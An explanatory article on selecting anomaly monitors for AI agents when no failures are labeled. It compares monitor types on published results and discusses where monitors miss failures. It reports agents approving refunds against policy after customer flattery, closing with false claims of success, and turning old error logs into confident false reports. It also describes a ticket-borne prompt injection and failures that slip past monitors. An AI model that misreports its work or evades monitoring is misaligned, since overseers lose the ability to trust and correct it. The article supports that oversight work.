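# Choosing behavioural anomaly monitors for AI agents when no incidents are labeled

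## Monitoring agents before any failure has been confirmed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and reacting to the results over many steps. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office work, often with nobody watching as they run. One way to monitor them is anomaly detection, a much older branch of statistics and machine learning. The operator records what the agent normally does, scores each new piece of work by how far it departs from that, and sends the highest-scoring work to a person. There are many detection methods, most with several settings, and they give different cases the highest scores. People usually choose among them by testing them on past cases whose outcomes someone has checked, but an operator who has just deployed an agent has few or no such cases.

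### A refund agent

For example, a retailer's agent might answer customers by chat. It can look up orders, read the returns policy, issue refunds and hand the conversation to an employee. A run is the full record of one conversation, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order (many papers use "trajectory" or "trace").

Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy, according to DigitalToday's summary of a CNBC report. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, gives a longer account of what seems to be the same case. A customer talked the agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review, and from then on the agent granted refunds more freely. Nobody had hacked it and no component had broken. Neither account names the company or includes logs, so it is hard to judge whether the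 review caused the change. The case is still worth keeping in mind because each of those runs could pass for ordinary, friendly service.

A monitor is a detection method with fixed settings that gives each run an anomaly score. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) build theirs from trusted runs, which are runs that can be identified as successful from what happened afterwards. They compute the average and spread of a measurement over the trusted runs, then score each new run by dividing its distance from that average by the spread. Their main measurement comes from inside the language model, but the same procedure works with simpler ones. If the retailer's trusted runs average six tool calls with a standard deviation of two, a run with fourteen calls scores 4. A run raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, which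 they set so that 10% of trusted runs would exceed it.

### Anomalous is not the same as misbehaving

The run with fourteen tool calls may belong to a customer whose order shipped in twelve parcels. The agent looked up each parcel, found the missing one and refunded it correctly, so the run is anomalous but not a failure. The agent might also refund another order a week after the return window closed, with the same lookup, refund call and polite closing message as in hundreds of proper refunds. That run breaks policy, but a monitor that counts tool calls gives it an ordinary score.

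*Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that leaves this gap open by design. It groups similar agent behaviour, highlights what is more common in one set of runs than in another, and leaves a person to judge whether that behaviour is a problem. The tool gets only a weak signal from misbehaviour that is equally common in every set, and misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible group. Other monitors miss other kinds of failure. How useful a monitor is to the retailer depends on whether the failures the retailer cares about are unusual in the way the monitor measures.

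### Ten runs and two monitors

The table below shows ten invented runs of the refund agent. Monitor A scores the number and order of tool calls, and monitor B scores the wording of the conversation. The outcome column shows the conclusion a careful reviewer would reach, which the operator normally does not have.

| Run | What happened | Outcome | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order-status question | good | 0.15 | 0.26 |
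| 2 | Refund within policy | good | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Refund, order in twelve parcels | good | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Same order refunded twice | failure | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Refund a week after the window closed | failure | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Address change | good | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 7 | Customer writes in Portuguese | good | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 8 | Refund refused, customer angry | good | 0.47 | 0.74 |
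| 9 | Exchange for another size | good | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 10 | Refund within policy | good | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are failures, here 2 in 10. With a threshold of 0.60, monitor A raises alarms on runs 3, 4 and 9. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are failures, is 1 in 3, and its recall, the share of failures that trigger an alarm, is 1 in 2. Monitor B raises alarms on runs 5, 7 and 8 and has the same precision and recall, but it catches the other failure.

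Two other measures use the whole ranking, without a threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn failure scores higher than a randomly drawn good run, so guessing gives 0.5. Two failures and eight good runs make 16 pairs. The failure scores higher in 12 of them under monitor A, for an AUROC of 0.75, and in 13 under monitor B, for 0.81. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It is the mean of the precision values at each failure's place in the list. Monitor A ranks the failures 1st and 6th, which gives (1/1 + 2/6)/2 = 0.67. Monitor B ranks them 2nd and 4th, which gives (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50.

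B is better by AUROC, and A by average precision. A is the better choice for a retailer with time to read only one run, because the run it ranks first is a real failure. If the retailer has time to read four, B is better because its top four include both failures.

Real failure rates are usually far below 20%, which greatly reduces precision. Naagarajan and Streif report that their monitor, with its threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, has a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. Both figures correspond to a recall of about 63%. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, the monitor would raise roughly 63 true alarms and 990 false ones. AUROC would be the same at both failure rates because it doesn't depend on the base rate, so a monitor with a respectable AUROC can still produce almost entirely false alarms.

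### The selection problem

In *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues formally define the problem for outlier detection in general. They start with a pool of candidates $M_1, \dots, M_N$, each a detection method with particular settings, and a set of unlabeled cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Running candidate $i$ on the cases gives a list of scores $s_i$. The task is to pick one candidate whose scores detect the outliers well. Researchers use the true labels only afterwards, to grade the pick.

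Pools of candidate detectors get large quickly. Ma and colleagues started with eight detection methods and ended with 297 candidates. One method, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. It produced 36 candidates, one for each combination of twelve neighbourhood sizes and three distance measures. Ma and colleagues stress that no candidate is best on all data and that the field has no accepted formula for comparing candidates without labels.

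For agents, each $x_j$ is a run, and the operator may also hold a set $T$ of trusted runs. Write $y_j = 1$ if run $j$ is a failure and 0 if it is not, and let $Q$ be a measure such as average precision. The operator wants

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; Q(s_i, y)$$

without knowing $y$. A selection method is any procedure that names a monitor $\hat{\imath}$ from the runs, the scores and $T$ alone. The price of a poor pick is the gap $Q(s_{i^*}, y) - Q(s_{\hat{\imath}}, y)$. In the ten-run table, choosing B when average precision is what matters costs 0.17. The operator cannot compute this gap either, so a bad choice of monitor does not announce itself.

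Ma and colleagues worked with tables of numbers, where every case has the same columns, and most of the research on selection uses tables or time series. Agent runs vary in length and mix free text with tool calls, so it is largely unknown how far the findings apply to agents.

### Why the labels are missing

Serious misbehaviour is rare. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months and found no real case at the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agent. These counts exclude anything the monitor missed. Ordinary task failures are much more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts 1,730 failures in 9,876 runs (about 18%) on τ²-bench, a public test in which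 agents serve simulated customers. The retailer does not know its own base rate in advance, and it could lie anywhere between these extremes.

Many failures are also silent, with no crash or error message. In 616 of Advani's 1,730 failures, the agent's closing message reported the job as done. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent and gives a median time to detection of 72 hours. The true share of silent incidents is probably higher, because undetected incidents can't be counted. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 silent-failure incidents over eight weeks in a single production agent system. Some went unnoticed for weeks, and in four the language model turned old alerts or error logs into confident false reports to the user. Mistaken refunds are harder to detect because the customers who receive them have little reason to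 complain.

Reading runs to find failures takes a lot of expert time. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts each spent about 31 minutes on a longer run (33 steps on average) and 14 minutes on a short one (8 steps), for a total of 346 hours on 289 runs. The three annotators of *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) needed 84.3 hours between them and were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Over 184 runs, that is 27.5 minutes per run for all three combined, though *MAADBench* (2026) gives it as the time per annotator. For another benchmark, with one annotator and four rounds of verification, *MAADBench* gives 115 person-minutes per run.

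These annotators had to find where a run went wrong, which is harder than deciding whether a refund followed policy, so the retailer's reviewers might be faster. Even so, at a base rate of 1%, they would have to read about 2,000 random runs to find 20 failures, which would take about 470 hours at 14 minutes per run.

Labels also become outdated. Advani trained a text-based detector on labeled runs from 2024 models and tested it on runs from newer models in the successor benchmark, where its AUROC was only about 0.7. The same kind of detector reached about 0.83 when it was trained and tested on separate tasks within the newer benchmark. A change of model alone does not necessarily make old labels useless. When Advani held out one of eight model families from training but kept the tasks the same, the average AUROC was still about 0.9. Naagarajan and Streif, however, warn that in their own method,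 a reference built from one agent's trusted runs does not work for a different agent, and that each deployment needs its own reference.

Other organisations' failures can only partly substitute for the retailer's own. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public incidents involving agents, with sources and labels for mechanism and outcome. The retailer can use it to identify kinds of failure to think about. But Kumar and colleagues say that the registry does not support estimates of failure rates, and the retailer's monitors cannot score a description of someone else's incident as they would a run.

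### Three starting points

An operator with no labels has a set of runs that are mostly good but include an unknown number of failures. Any method for choosing a monitor must therefore rely on patterns in the runs and in the monitors' scores.

More often the operator can also assemble some trusted runs. The retailer might trust a run if the refund matches the order database, falls inside the return window and passes a later audit. The absence of a complaint would be a poor criterion, for the reason given above. The operator can use trusted runs to fit a monitor and estimate how often it raises false alarms, but cannot use them to estimate recall directly because they contain no failures.

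The third case is a handful of confirmed failures, perhaps from an audit or a chargeback. These provide real but very limited evidence about recall. If run 4, the double refund, is the only confirmed failure, comparing it with the eight good runs in the table gives monitor A an AUROC of 1.0 and monitor B 0.75. If run 5 were the only confirmed failure instead, A would have 0.50 and B 0.88. The retailer would pick a different monitor depending on which failure was confirmed first.

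### What cloud providers tell operators

Cloud providers already advise operators to build baselines and alert on deviations. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent, such as how often it picks each tool or escalates to a person, and sending behavioural anomalies to human review. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* adds that every type of agent needs its own metrics. For a customer-support agent, it suggests outgoing email volume and the number of lookups across different customers' records. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection service builds the baseline itself, then applies a fixed list of detections, such as a spike in sign-ins or access to unfamiliar resources. Administrators can mark a flagged agent as compromised or safe, and over time those verdicts could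 supply some of the missing labels. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes lightweight statistical detectors that pick out unusual sessions for closer automated analysis.

Operators get little guidance on which detector to use. AWS tells them to choose their metrics carefully, then names one detector, its own CloudWatch Anomaly Detection. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the service builds a separate model for each combination of metric and statistic, and each model learns a band of expected values from up to two weeks of data. Another setting controls how quickly the band adapts. With five metrics, three statistics and two adaptation speeds, an operator would have to choose among thirty possible monitors within this one product. Google Cloud provides default detectors but no method for comparing them.

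AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* explains that a higher threshold makes the normal band wider, but leaves the operator to choose the number. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three, or an alarm when a session uses five times the average number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) or tool calls reach three times their usual rate. These may be sensible starting values for runaway costs, but AWS gives no procedure for checking them against an operator's own runs. They can also miss failures that don't increase usage, such as a wrongful refund that uses no more tokens than a proper one.

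Part of the advice also assumes that someone knows which past periods were normal. AWS calls it critical to exclude unusual events, such as outages, from the baseline's training data, but an operator cannot exclude a failure that nobody noticed. Updating the baseline creates a similar problem. AWS recommends rolling updates because a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, but its *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* warns that faster adaptation makes the model more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. An agent slowly becoming more generous with refunds is such a change. AWS also tells operators to run quarterly tests, but these check whether a flagged agent can be isolated and its records preserved, not whether the detector would have flagged it.

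## How candidate monitors turn a run into an anomaly score

The thirty possible CloudWatch monitors all track simple metrics over time. An operator who builds monitors has more options, because a monitor can measure a run's size, the order of its tool calls, its wording or the numbers inside the language model that produced it. Each kind of monitor needs different data and has settings that change which runs score highest.

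### Run length and step count

The simplest monitors count something, such as the characters in the transcript or the steps in the run. A step is one tool call with its result, or one message from the agent. The operator can use the count itself as the score, or subtract the trusted runs' average and divide by their standard deviation, as with the run of fourteen tool calls. Both scores rank the runs in the same order as long as every run is compared with the same set of trusted runs.

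The operator has a few important settings to choose: what to count, whether each type of task gets its own reference, and whether unusually short runs also count as suspicious. An agent in trouble may keep trying for a long time, or it may give up at once. In an early batch of runs by Naagarajan and Streif, 14 of 34 failures on airline tasks consisted of a single action. A monitor that treats only long runs as anomalous gives such failures its lowest scores. Scoring distance from the average in either direction would catch them, but it would also raise the scores of quick successes.

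Length also depends on how hard the task is. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. Hard tasks tend to need more steps and fail more often, so a length monitor may mostly rank runs by the difficulty of the customer's task.

### Repetition and unusual routes

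An agent that is stuck often repeats itself, and a monitor can look for the repetition directly. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, do this in two stages. The monitor lists the run's operations in time order and counts how often each sequence of three or more consecutive operations occurs. If $w(S)$ is the count for sequence $S$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all such counts in the run, the sequence is a possible cycle when

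$$w(S) > \mu + k\sigma.$$

The operator sets $k$. This stage needs no trusted runs, since the mean and standard deviation come from the run itself.

The other stage checks whether the repeated work produced anything new. An embedding model turns each operation's output into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The monitor raises an alarm if the run contains a possible cycle and the similarity between two related outputs exceeds a second threshold. The result is a yes or no, but an operator who wants a graded score could use the largest value of $(w(S)-\mu)/\sigma$.

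The twelve-parcel refund shows why the second stage is useful. Twelve lookups in a row resemble a loop, but each returns a different parcel. The similarity check can still go wrong here, because parcel records with the same layout might count as near duplicates. In George and colleagues' test application, which answered stock market questions, the price histories of two different companies often did.

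Their test set had 1,575 runs, of which 57 contained a harmful cycle. Counting sequences gave a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.88, and checking similarity alone gave 0.16 and 0.91. Combining the two gave 0.62 and 0.86, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.72. These results come from the best settings, which George and colleagues could identify only because they had labels. Another version they tried, which counts how often one operation directly launches another, shows most clearly how much the settings matter. Raising its threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations cut false alarms from 1,179 to 240 but increased missed cycles from 1 to 49. An operator without labels would see fewer alarms but couldn't tell that the monitor was missing more cycles.

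Graph monitors check the route a run takes through the system. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a multi-agent system as a graph in which each node is an agent or a tool and each edge is a message or a tool call. Language models check the nodes for behaviour outside an agent's role and the edges for malicious instructions. The monitor also compares the whole route with a library of attack paths, which a language model drafts and security experts correct. The operator therefore has to maintain the library and the security policies and set the confidence thresholds. He, Wu and colleagues decided against treating every route outside the predicted normal ones as an attack, because this would cause too many false alarms.

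In one of He and colleagues' two case studies, an email assistant, the attacks used the same route as legitimate replies, so the monitor had to detect them from message content. They give no detection rates for either case. Naagarajan and Streif tested a much simpler graph monitor, loosely based on this one. It records which tool follows which in the trusted runs, then scores a new run by the share of its transitions that never occur in the trusted runs, plus the rate at which a tool follows itself.

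### Permitted sequences of tool calls

An operator can also use trusted runs to write down what the agent is allowed to do next. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, turns logs of normal runs into a firewall that can stop a tool call before it takes effect. *TraceAegis* (2025) similarly learns a hierarchy of tool calls from normal runs and checks new runs against it. Dang's profiler builds the rules in four steps:

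1. It assigns each tool call in the logs to a state, which consists of the tool's name and the names of up to three tools before it.
2. It records every move from one state to the next, together with the arguments of the call.
3. It derives limits on the arguments for each move. Numbers must lie between the lowest and highest values on record, each moved outward by 5%. The embedding of a free-text argument must lie within a set distance of the average. Categories, and sensitive values such as file paths, must exactly match an earlier value.
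4. It deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward moves, because so few examples do not give reliable limits.

When the agent makes a call, the firewall checks whether the transition from the previous call is in its records and then checks the arguments. It blocks the call if either check fails. Dang gives the example of a customer-service agent that normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. An attacker hides an instruction in the ticket, and the agent tries to email the attacker immediately after reading it. Both actions are normal, but in its normal runs the agent never sends an email straight after reading a ticket.

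The number of earlier tools in each state affects both how many attacks succeed and how many normal tasks fail. Dang built attacks whose individual calls look harmless. All succeeded when each state included one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none with three. Including more tools splits the normal runs among so many rare states that the firewall starts blocking legitimate work. This caused 2.0% of normal tasks to fail with three earlier tools, 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five.

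Across a wider range of attacks on three agents with fixed workflows, Dang's firewall cut the attackers' success rate from 79.0% to 2.2%. It did less well with agents whose work is more open-ended, where 8.6% of attacks succeeded against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. All of these attacks were attempts to make an agent do something outside its normal work. The refund a week after the window closed follows the normal order of calls, so the firewall would stop it only if one of the arguments was unusual.

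Computer scientists call such a map of states and permitted moves a finite automaton. An automaton that only accepts or rejects runs can be a poor detector of ordinary failures. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata from twelve public datasets, using successful and failed runs together. They used only the agent's last action as the state and scored each run by how much of it the automaton could replay. The AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, because nearly every run replayed almost completely.

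Cho and colleagues got more information from the same automata by measuring how surprising each action was. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability of the action at step $t$, given the state before it, the average surprise of a run with $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_1} + \dots + \log_2\frac{1}{p_T}\right).$$

Each probability comes from counting what followed that state in past runs. Cho and colleagues add one to every count so that a new action does not have zero probability. Suppose the retailer's agent has six possible actions, and that in 100 past cases it followed an order lookup by reading the returns policy 80 times and by refunding immediately 5 times. With one added to each count, reading the policy has probability 81/106 and contributes 0.4 bits of surprise. An immediate refund has probability 6/106 and contributes 4.1 bits. An action that has never followed a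 lookup has probability 1/106 and contributes 6.7 bits.

Cho and colleagues fed averages, maxima and other summaries of surprise into classifiers, along with features such as message length and error rate. The classifiers, which were trained on labeled failures, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on one dataset. This suggests that the order of actions carries useful information, but it is unclear how well average surprise would work without labels.

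Cho and colleagues' results also differ from Dang's on how many past actions a monitor should use to calculate surprise. Using two instead of one lowered Cho and colleagues' AUROC by 0.021 on average, whereas Dang's firewall needed three. The results probably differ because Dang tested attacks that take the agent off its usual path, while most of Cho and colleagues' datasets contain ordinary task failures. If so, the best number depends on the kind of failure, which the operator does not yet know.

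### Distance from trusted text

Naagarajan and Streif's text monitor uses a small open embedding model to convert the first 4,000 characters of what the agent wrote in a run into one vector. It does the same for each trusted run and averages those vectors. A run's anomaly score is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between its vector and that average.

The settings include the embedding model, the cut-off and the text to embed, which could be only the closing message or could include the customer's messages. In the early batch of 165 runs, two embedding models gave AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.854 and a third gave 0.814, so the choice of model had a modest effect there. Using one average for all trusted runs is a stronger assumption. A conversation in Portuguese lies far from an average of English ones however well the agent handles it, as with run 7 in the ten-run table. The retailer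 could reduce this problem by keeping a separate average for each language or type of request, but each average would then be calculated from fewer trusted runs.

### Distance from trusted activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long vector of intermediate results, called activations. Naagarajan and Streif record the activations of the last layer at the moment just before the agent acts. For the smaller Llama model they tested, each step gives a vector $h_t$ with $d = 4096$ numbers. From all the steps of the trusted runs they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number. The score of step $t$ is

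$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t - \mu)/\sigma \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The formula divides by $\sigma$ number by number, and the double bars stand for the length of the resulting vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ makes scores comparable between models whose vectors have different dimensions. If every number in a step's vector is one standard deviation from its mean, the step scores 1 for any $d$.

The run's score is $\max_t z_t$, the score of its most unusual step. Naagarajan and Streif chose this rule before seeing the results because they assumed one very unusual step was enough to make a whole run abnormal. They later compared it with the average over all steps, the average of the three highest steps, and the last step alone. Taking the maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. Applying each of these four rules at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers would produce 128 candidate monitors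 from this one method.

This monitor adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But the operator needs access to the activations, which companies that offer models over the internet normally don't provide. A retailer using such a model has to rely on text, tool calls and counts.

An operator with several monitors can add their scores together. Naagarajan and Streif put each signal $s$ on a common scale using its mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_s$ over the trusted runs, then add the results with equal weight:

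$$D = \sum_s \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\hat{\sigma}_s}.$$

The three signals are the activation distance, the text distance and whether any tool call returned an error. A run's score is the sum of its deviations from the trusted average on these signals, measured in standard deviations, and doesn't use any data on failures. For example, a run that is 2.0 standard deviations above the average on activations, 1.1 above on text and 0.4 below on tool errors scores 2.7.

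Using labels to tune the weights barely helped. On the early batch of 165 runs, the tuned sum had an AUROC of 0.862 and the equal-weight sum 0.859. Text alone scored 0.857, so there was little for tuning to improve. The equal-weight figure is too high because the monitor compared each trusted run with an average that included that run. When Naagarajan and Streif left each trusted run out of its own reference, the equal-weight sum scored 0.813, the figure they expect in deployment.

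### A language model as judge

Another common approach is to give the transcript to a language model and ask whether the agent succeeded. This produces a score, so an operator can put the judge in the same pool as the other candidate monitors, although it is not strictly anomaly detection because the judge has no record of what is normal for this agent. The settings are the judge model, the prompt wording, the parts of the run to include, and the answer format.

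A judge's answer format can make it useless. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B for a failure score from 0 to 100, and it gave 100 to 640 of 660 runs and 0 to the rest. They then asked for a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability the model assigned to the failure answer as the score. This produced hundreds of distinct scores, but the AUROC was only 0.433. On average, the judge gave successful runs a slightly higher probability of failure than it gave failed ones.

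Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on customer-service runs from τ²-bench. The judges had to separate runs that succeeded from runs in which the agent wrongly reported success. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shown the run without the agent's closing message, had an AUROC of 0.640. Giving the same judge the benchmark's own specification of the task did not help (0.632).

The judges seem to have relied on how the agent sounded. All of these runs had failed, but the judges rated runs with words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Advani also tested three of the judges on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps for email, shopping and payments, and gave them only the sequence of software calls. The judges had to distinguish false reports of success from acknowledged failures. The best AUROC was 0.54, apparently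 because the judges took long and complicated sequences as a sign of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.368 to 0.274 when the prompt included a checklist.

If reviewers read the highest-scoring 10% of τ²-bench runs, they would find 72% of false successes with Advani's best text classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the classifiers needed labeled runs, and their AUROC was no higher than 0.70 when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse.

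Judges have done better elsewhere. In *AutoRAS* (2026), four language models agreed with human annotators on about 95% of 900 yes-or-no judgments, which covered nine types of failure in each of 100 runs. Those runs were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a reader can often check the reasoning from the transcript. Agreement is also easier to reach if most of the nine answers for each run are "no", as seems likely. Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, but the transcript they read may still not show whether a refund reached the customer's account. A judge that could query the order database might settle this, but it would cost more to build and run.

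### Seven monitors on the same runs

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the agents, tasks and failures differ. Naagarajan and Streif's main experiment allows a direct comparison of seven monitors by scoring them on the same 660 runs of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, served customers of an airline and a shop, and another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, played the customers. Only 64 runs succeeded, meaning that the database ended in the correct state, and these were the trusted runs. Monitors that needed a reference never scored a trusted run against a reference that included it.

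The table shows each monitor's AUROC. Naagarajan and Streif do not report separate airline and retail figures for the two detectors based on repetition and routes.

| Monitor | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection, both stages | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
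| Tool transitions absent from trusted runs | 0.619 | – | – |
| Text distance | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activation distance came first overall and was the only monitor that worked about equally well in both settings. Its lead over transcript length is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Its lead over step count is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activation distance, 0.652 to 0.777 for step count) and Naagarajan and Streif did not include step count in the comparisons they planned in advance. On airline tasks, step count did almost as well as activation distance, which uses thousands of numbers from inside the model.

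Activation distance also partly measures run length. A longer run has more steps, and so more chances of a very unusual one. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. After the same adjustment, text distance had an AUROC of 0.543, close to chance.

The cycle detector was at a disadvantage because most of these agents failed by giving up. Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt it from George and colleagues' description, using a simpler measure of text similarity. The part that checks for repeated tool calls found none in nearly three quarters of the failures, and on its own had an AUROC of 0.570.

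Failures with visible symptoms were easier to find. On the early batch, checking whether any tool had returned an error gave an AUROC of 0.684. To test the monitors without this clue, Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error, combining old and new runs to have enough data, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. On these runs, activation distance had an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720, and text distance had an AUROC of 0.582, with an interval that included 0.5. Even the best monitor in the study was not much better than guessing when failures involved no tool error.

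The retailer's situation differs from this experiment in at least two ways. Its agent would presumably succeed far more often than one time in ten. The retailer is also worried about wrongful refunds, whereas only 66 of the 596 failures included an action that made the correct outcome impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early.

A smaller comparison from the early batch is more relevant to wrongful refunds. In 82 failures the agent had sent a wrong instruction to change the database, and in 62 it had given up. Both monitors were better at detecting the wrong instructions. Activation distance had an AUROC of 0.902 for wrong instructions and 0.763 for giving up, and text distance had 0.938 and 0.750. There were only 21 successful runs for comparison, and all four figures are probably too high because those runs had also helped to define the reference they were measured against.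 Some of the wrong instructions were also crude. In one, the agent tried to exchange items from an order number it had made up, #W0000000, and the system could not find the order. A late refund on a real order would probably be harder to detect.

### How the ranking changes

Failing runs were longer than successful ones for the airline but slightly shorter for the shop, so transcript length is a good monitor for the airline (0.740) and worse than guessing for the shop (0.456). Reversing the score would raise the shop's figure to 0.544, but an operator without labels would not know to reverse it.

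Text distance changed even more when a different model played the customer. With GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.805, slightly ahead of activation distance at 0.781. With Qwen2.5-32B, text distance fell to 0.547 and activation distance rose to 0.810. The agent and its decoding method were the same in both cases, and the text monitor measures only the agent's side of the conversation. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on 21 and 13 successful runs, but the drop is large. An operator who tested monitors with simulated customers could therefore choose one that does poorly with real ones. A monitor's performance might shift in a similar way if many real customers began to write through their own AI assistants.

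A monitor's settings can also change how it ranks against other monitors. Naagarajan and Streif tested Mistral-Small-24B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted confident wrong answers as failures. Text distance had an AUROC of 0.669. Activation distance had an AUROC of 0.631 when they took the maximum over steps, but matched text distance at 0.669 when they used only the last step.

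### Length and step count as the first test

The mathematics results also show that a simple count can be hard to beat. Naagarajan and Streif ran seven such tests, with different models on GSM8K and on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Activation distance beat transcript length by at least 0.14 AUROC in four tests, tied with it in one, and did worse in two. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, length had an AUROC of 0.76 and activation distance 0.65, although that test had only 100 runs.

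Cho and colleagues made a similar check on runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.659, and features based on the automaton had 0.790, so the automaton added information beyond length, at least with labels to train on. Their simpler monitor for stopping bad runs early used two rules, one about repetition and one about how many different states the agent had visited. Its F1 score was 0.904, but 84.3% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914.

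An operator should therefore include length and step count in the candidate pool and adopt another monitor only if it beats them. Part of this check needs no labels. The retailer can rank its runs by the new monitor and by step count, then compare the two lists. If the same runs are at the top of both, the new monitor adds little. If the lists differ, the new monitor may be finding failures that step count misses, or it may be flagging unusual but harmless runs, such as those with Portuguese-speaking customers or orders in twelve parcels.

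## Why normal runs alone cannot show which monitor is best

When two monitors flag different runs, collecting more trusted runs won't show which is better. Which monitor catches more failures depends on how the agent will fail, and trusted runs contain no failures.

### Two monitors and two possible futures

Suppose the retailer has 100 trusted runs and two candidate monitors. The loop monitor counts how often the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments. The access monitor counts the records the agent opens that belong to someone other than the customer in the conversation. The retailer sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 5 of the 100 trusted runs.

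In one possible future, the agent fails by getting stuck in loops, such as sending the same refund again and again. In another, it leaks data by looking up strangers' orders and revealing their addresses. The figures below are invented.

| Monitor | False alarms in 100 trusted runs | Recall if failures are loops | Recall if failures are leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop monitor | 5 | 90% | 5% |
| Access monitor | 5 | 5% | 90% |

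The trusted runs and their scores are identical in both futures, so any fixed rule based only on them picks the same monitor in both. In one of those futures, that monitor misses 95% of the failures. Choosing at random doesn't raise the average recall over the two futures. If the retailer picks the loop monitor with probability $p$, the expected recall is $0.90p + 0.05(1-p)$ for loops and $0.05p + 0.90(1-p)$ for leaks. These add up to 0.95, so the average is 47.5% whatever $p$ is. With 10,000 trusted runs, the retailer could estimate the false alarm rates more precisely but would still know nothing about the last two columns.

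The retailer could run both monitors and catch at least 90% of the failures in either future. But this could double the false alarms to 10, and the retailer would have to raise the thresholds and lose some recall to get back to 5. Neither monitor would detect a refund issued a week too late.

There is evidence of the same pattern in real data. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers. No detector was statistically better than the rest overall. The winner became clearer when the benchmark's creators generated anomalies of a single type. The local outlier factor did best on points that are odd only compared with their neighbours, while a method based on distance to the nearest neighbours did best on points far from everything else.

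### An odd group of runs

Most operators also have many unlabeled runs, some of which may be failures. Suppose 30 of the retailer's last 1,000 runs form a tight group. In each, a customer asks about a parcel, and the agent opens an order placed by someone else at the same address before it replies. This may be a sensible way to serve households that share deliveries, or the agent may be telling people what their flatmates have bought.

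Consider 30 runs that are similar to each other but far from the average run. A monitor that measures distance from the average ranks them near the top, while one that measures how isolated a run is ranks them near the bottom, because each has 29 close neighbours. The distance monitor is much better if the group is harmful, but it gives reviewers 30 false alarms if the group is harmless. The runs and their scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which monitor is better.

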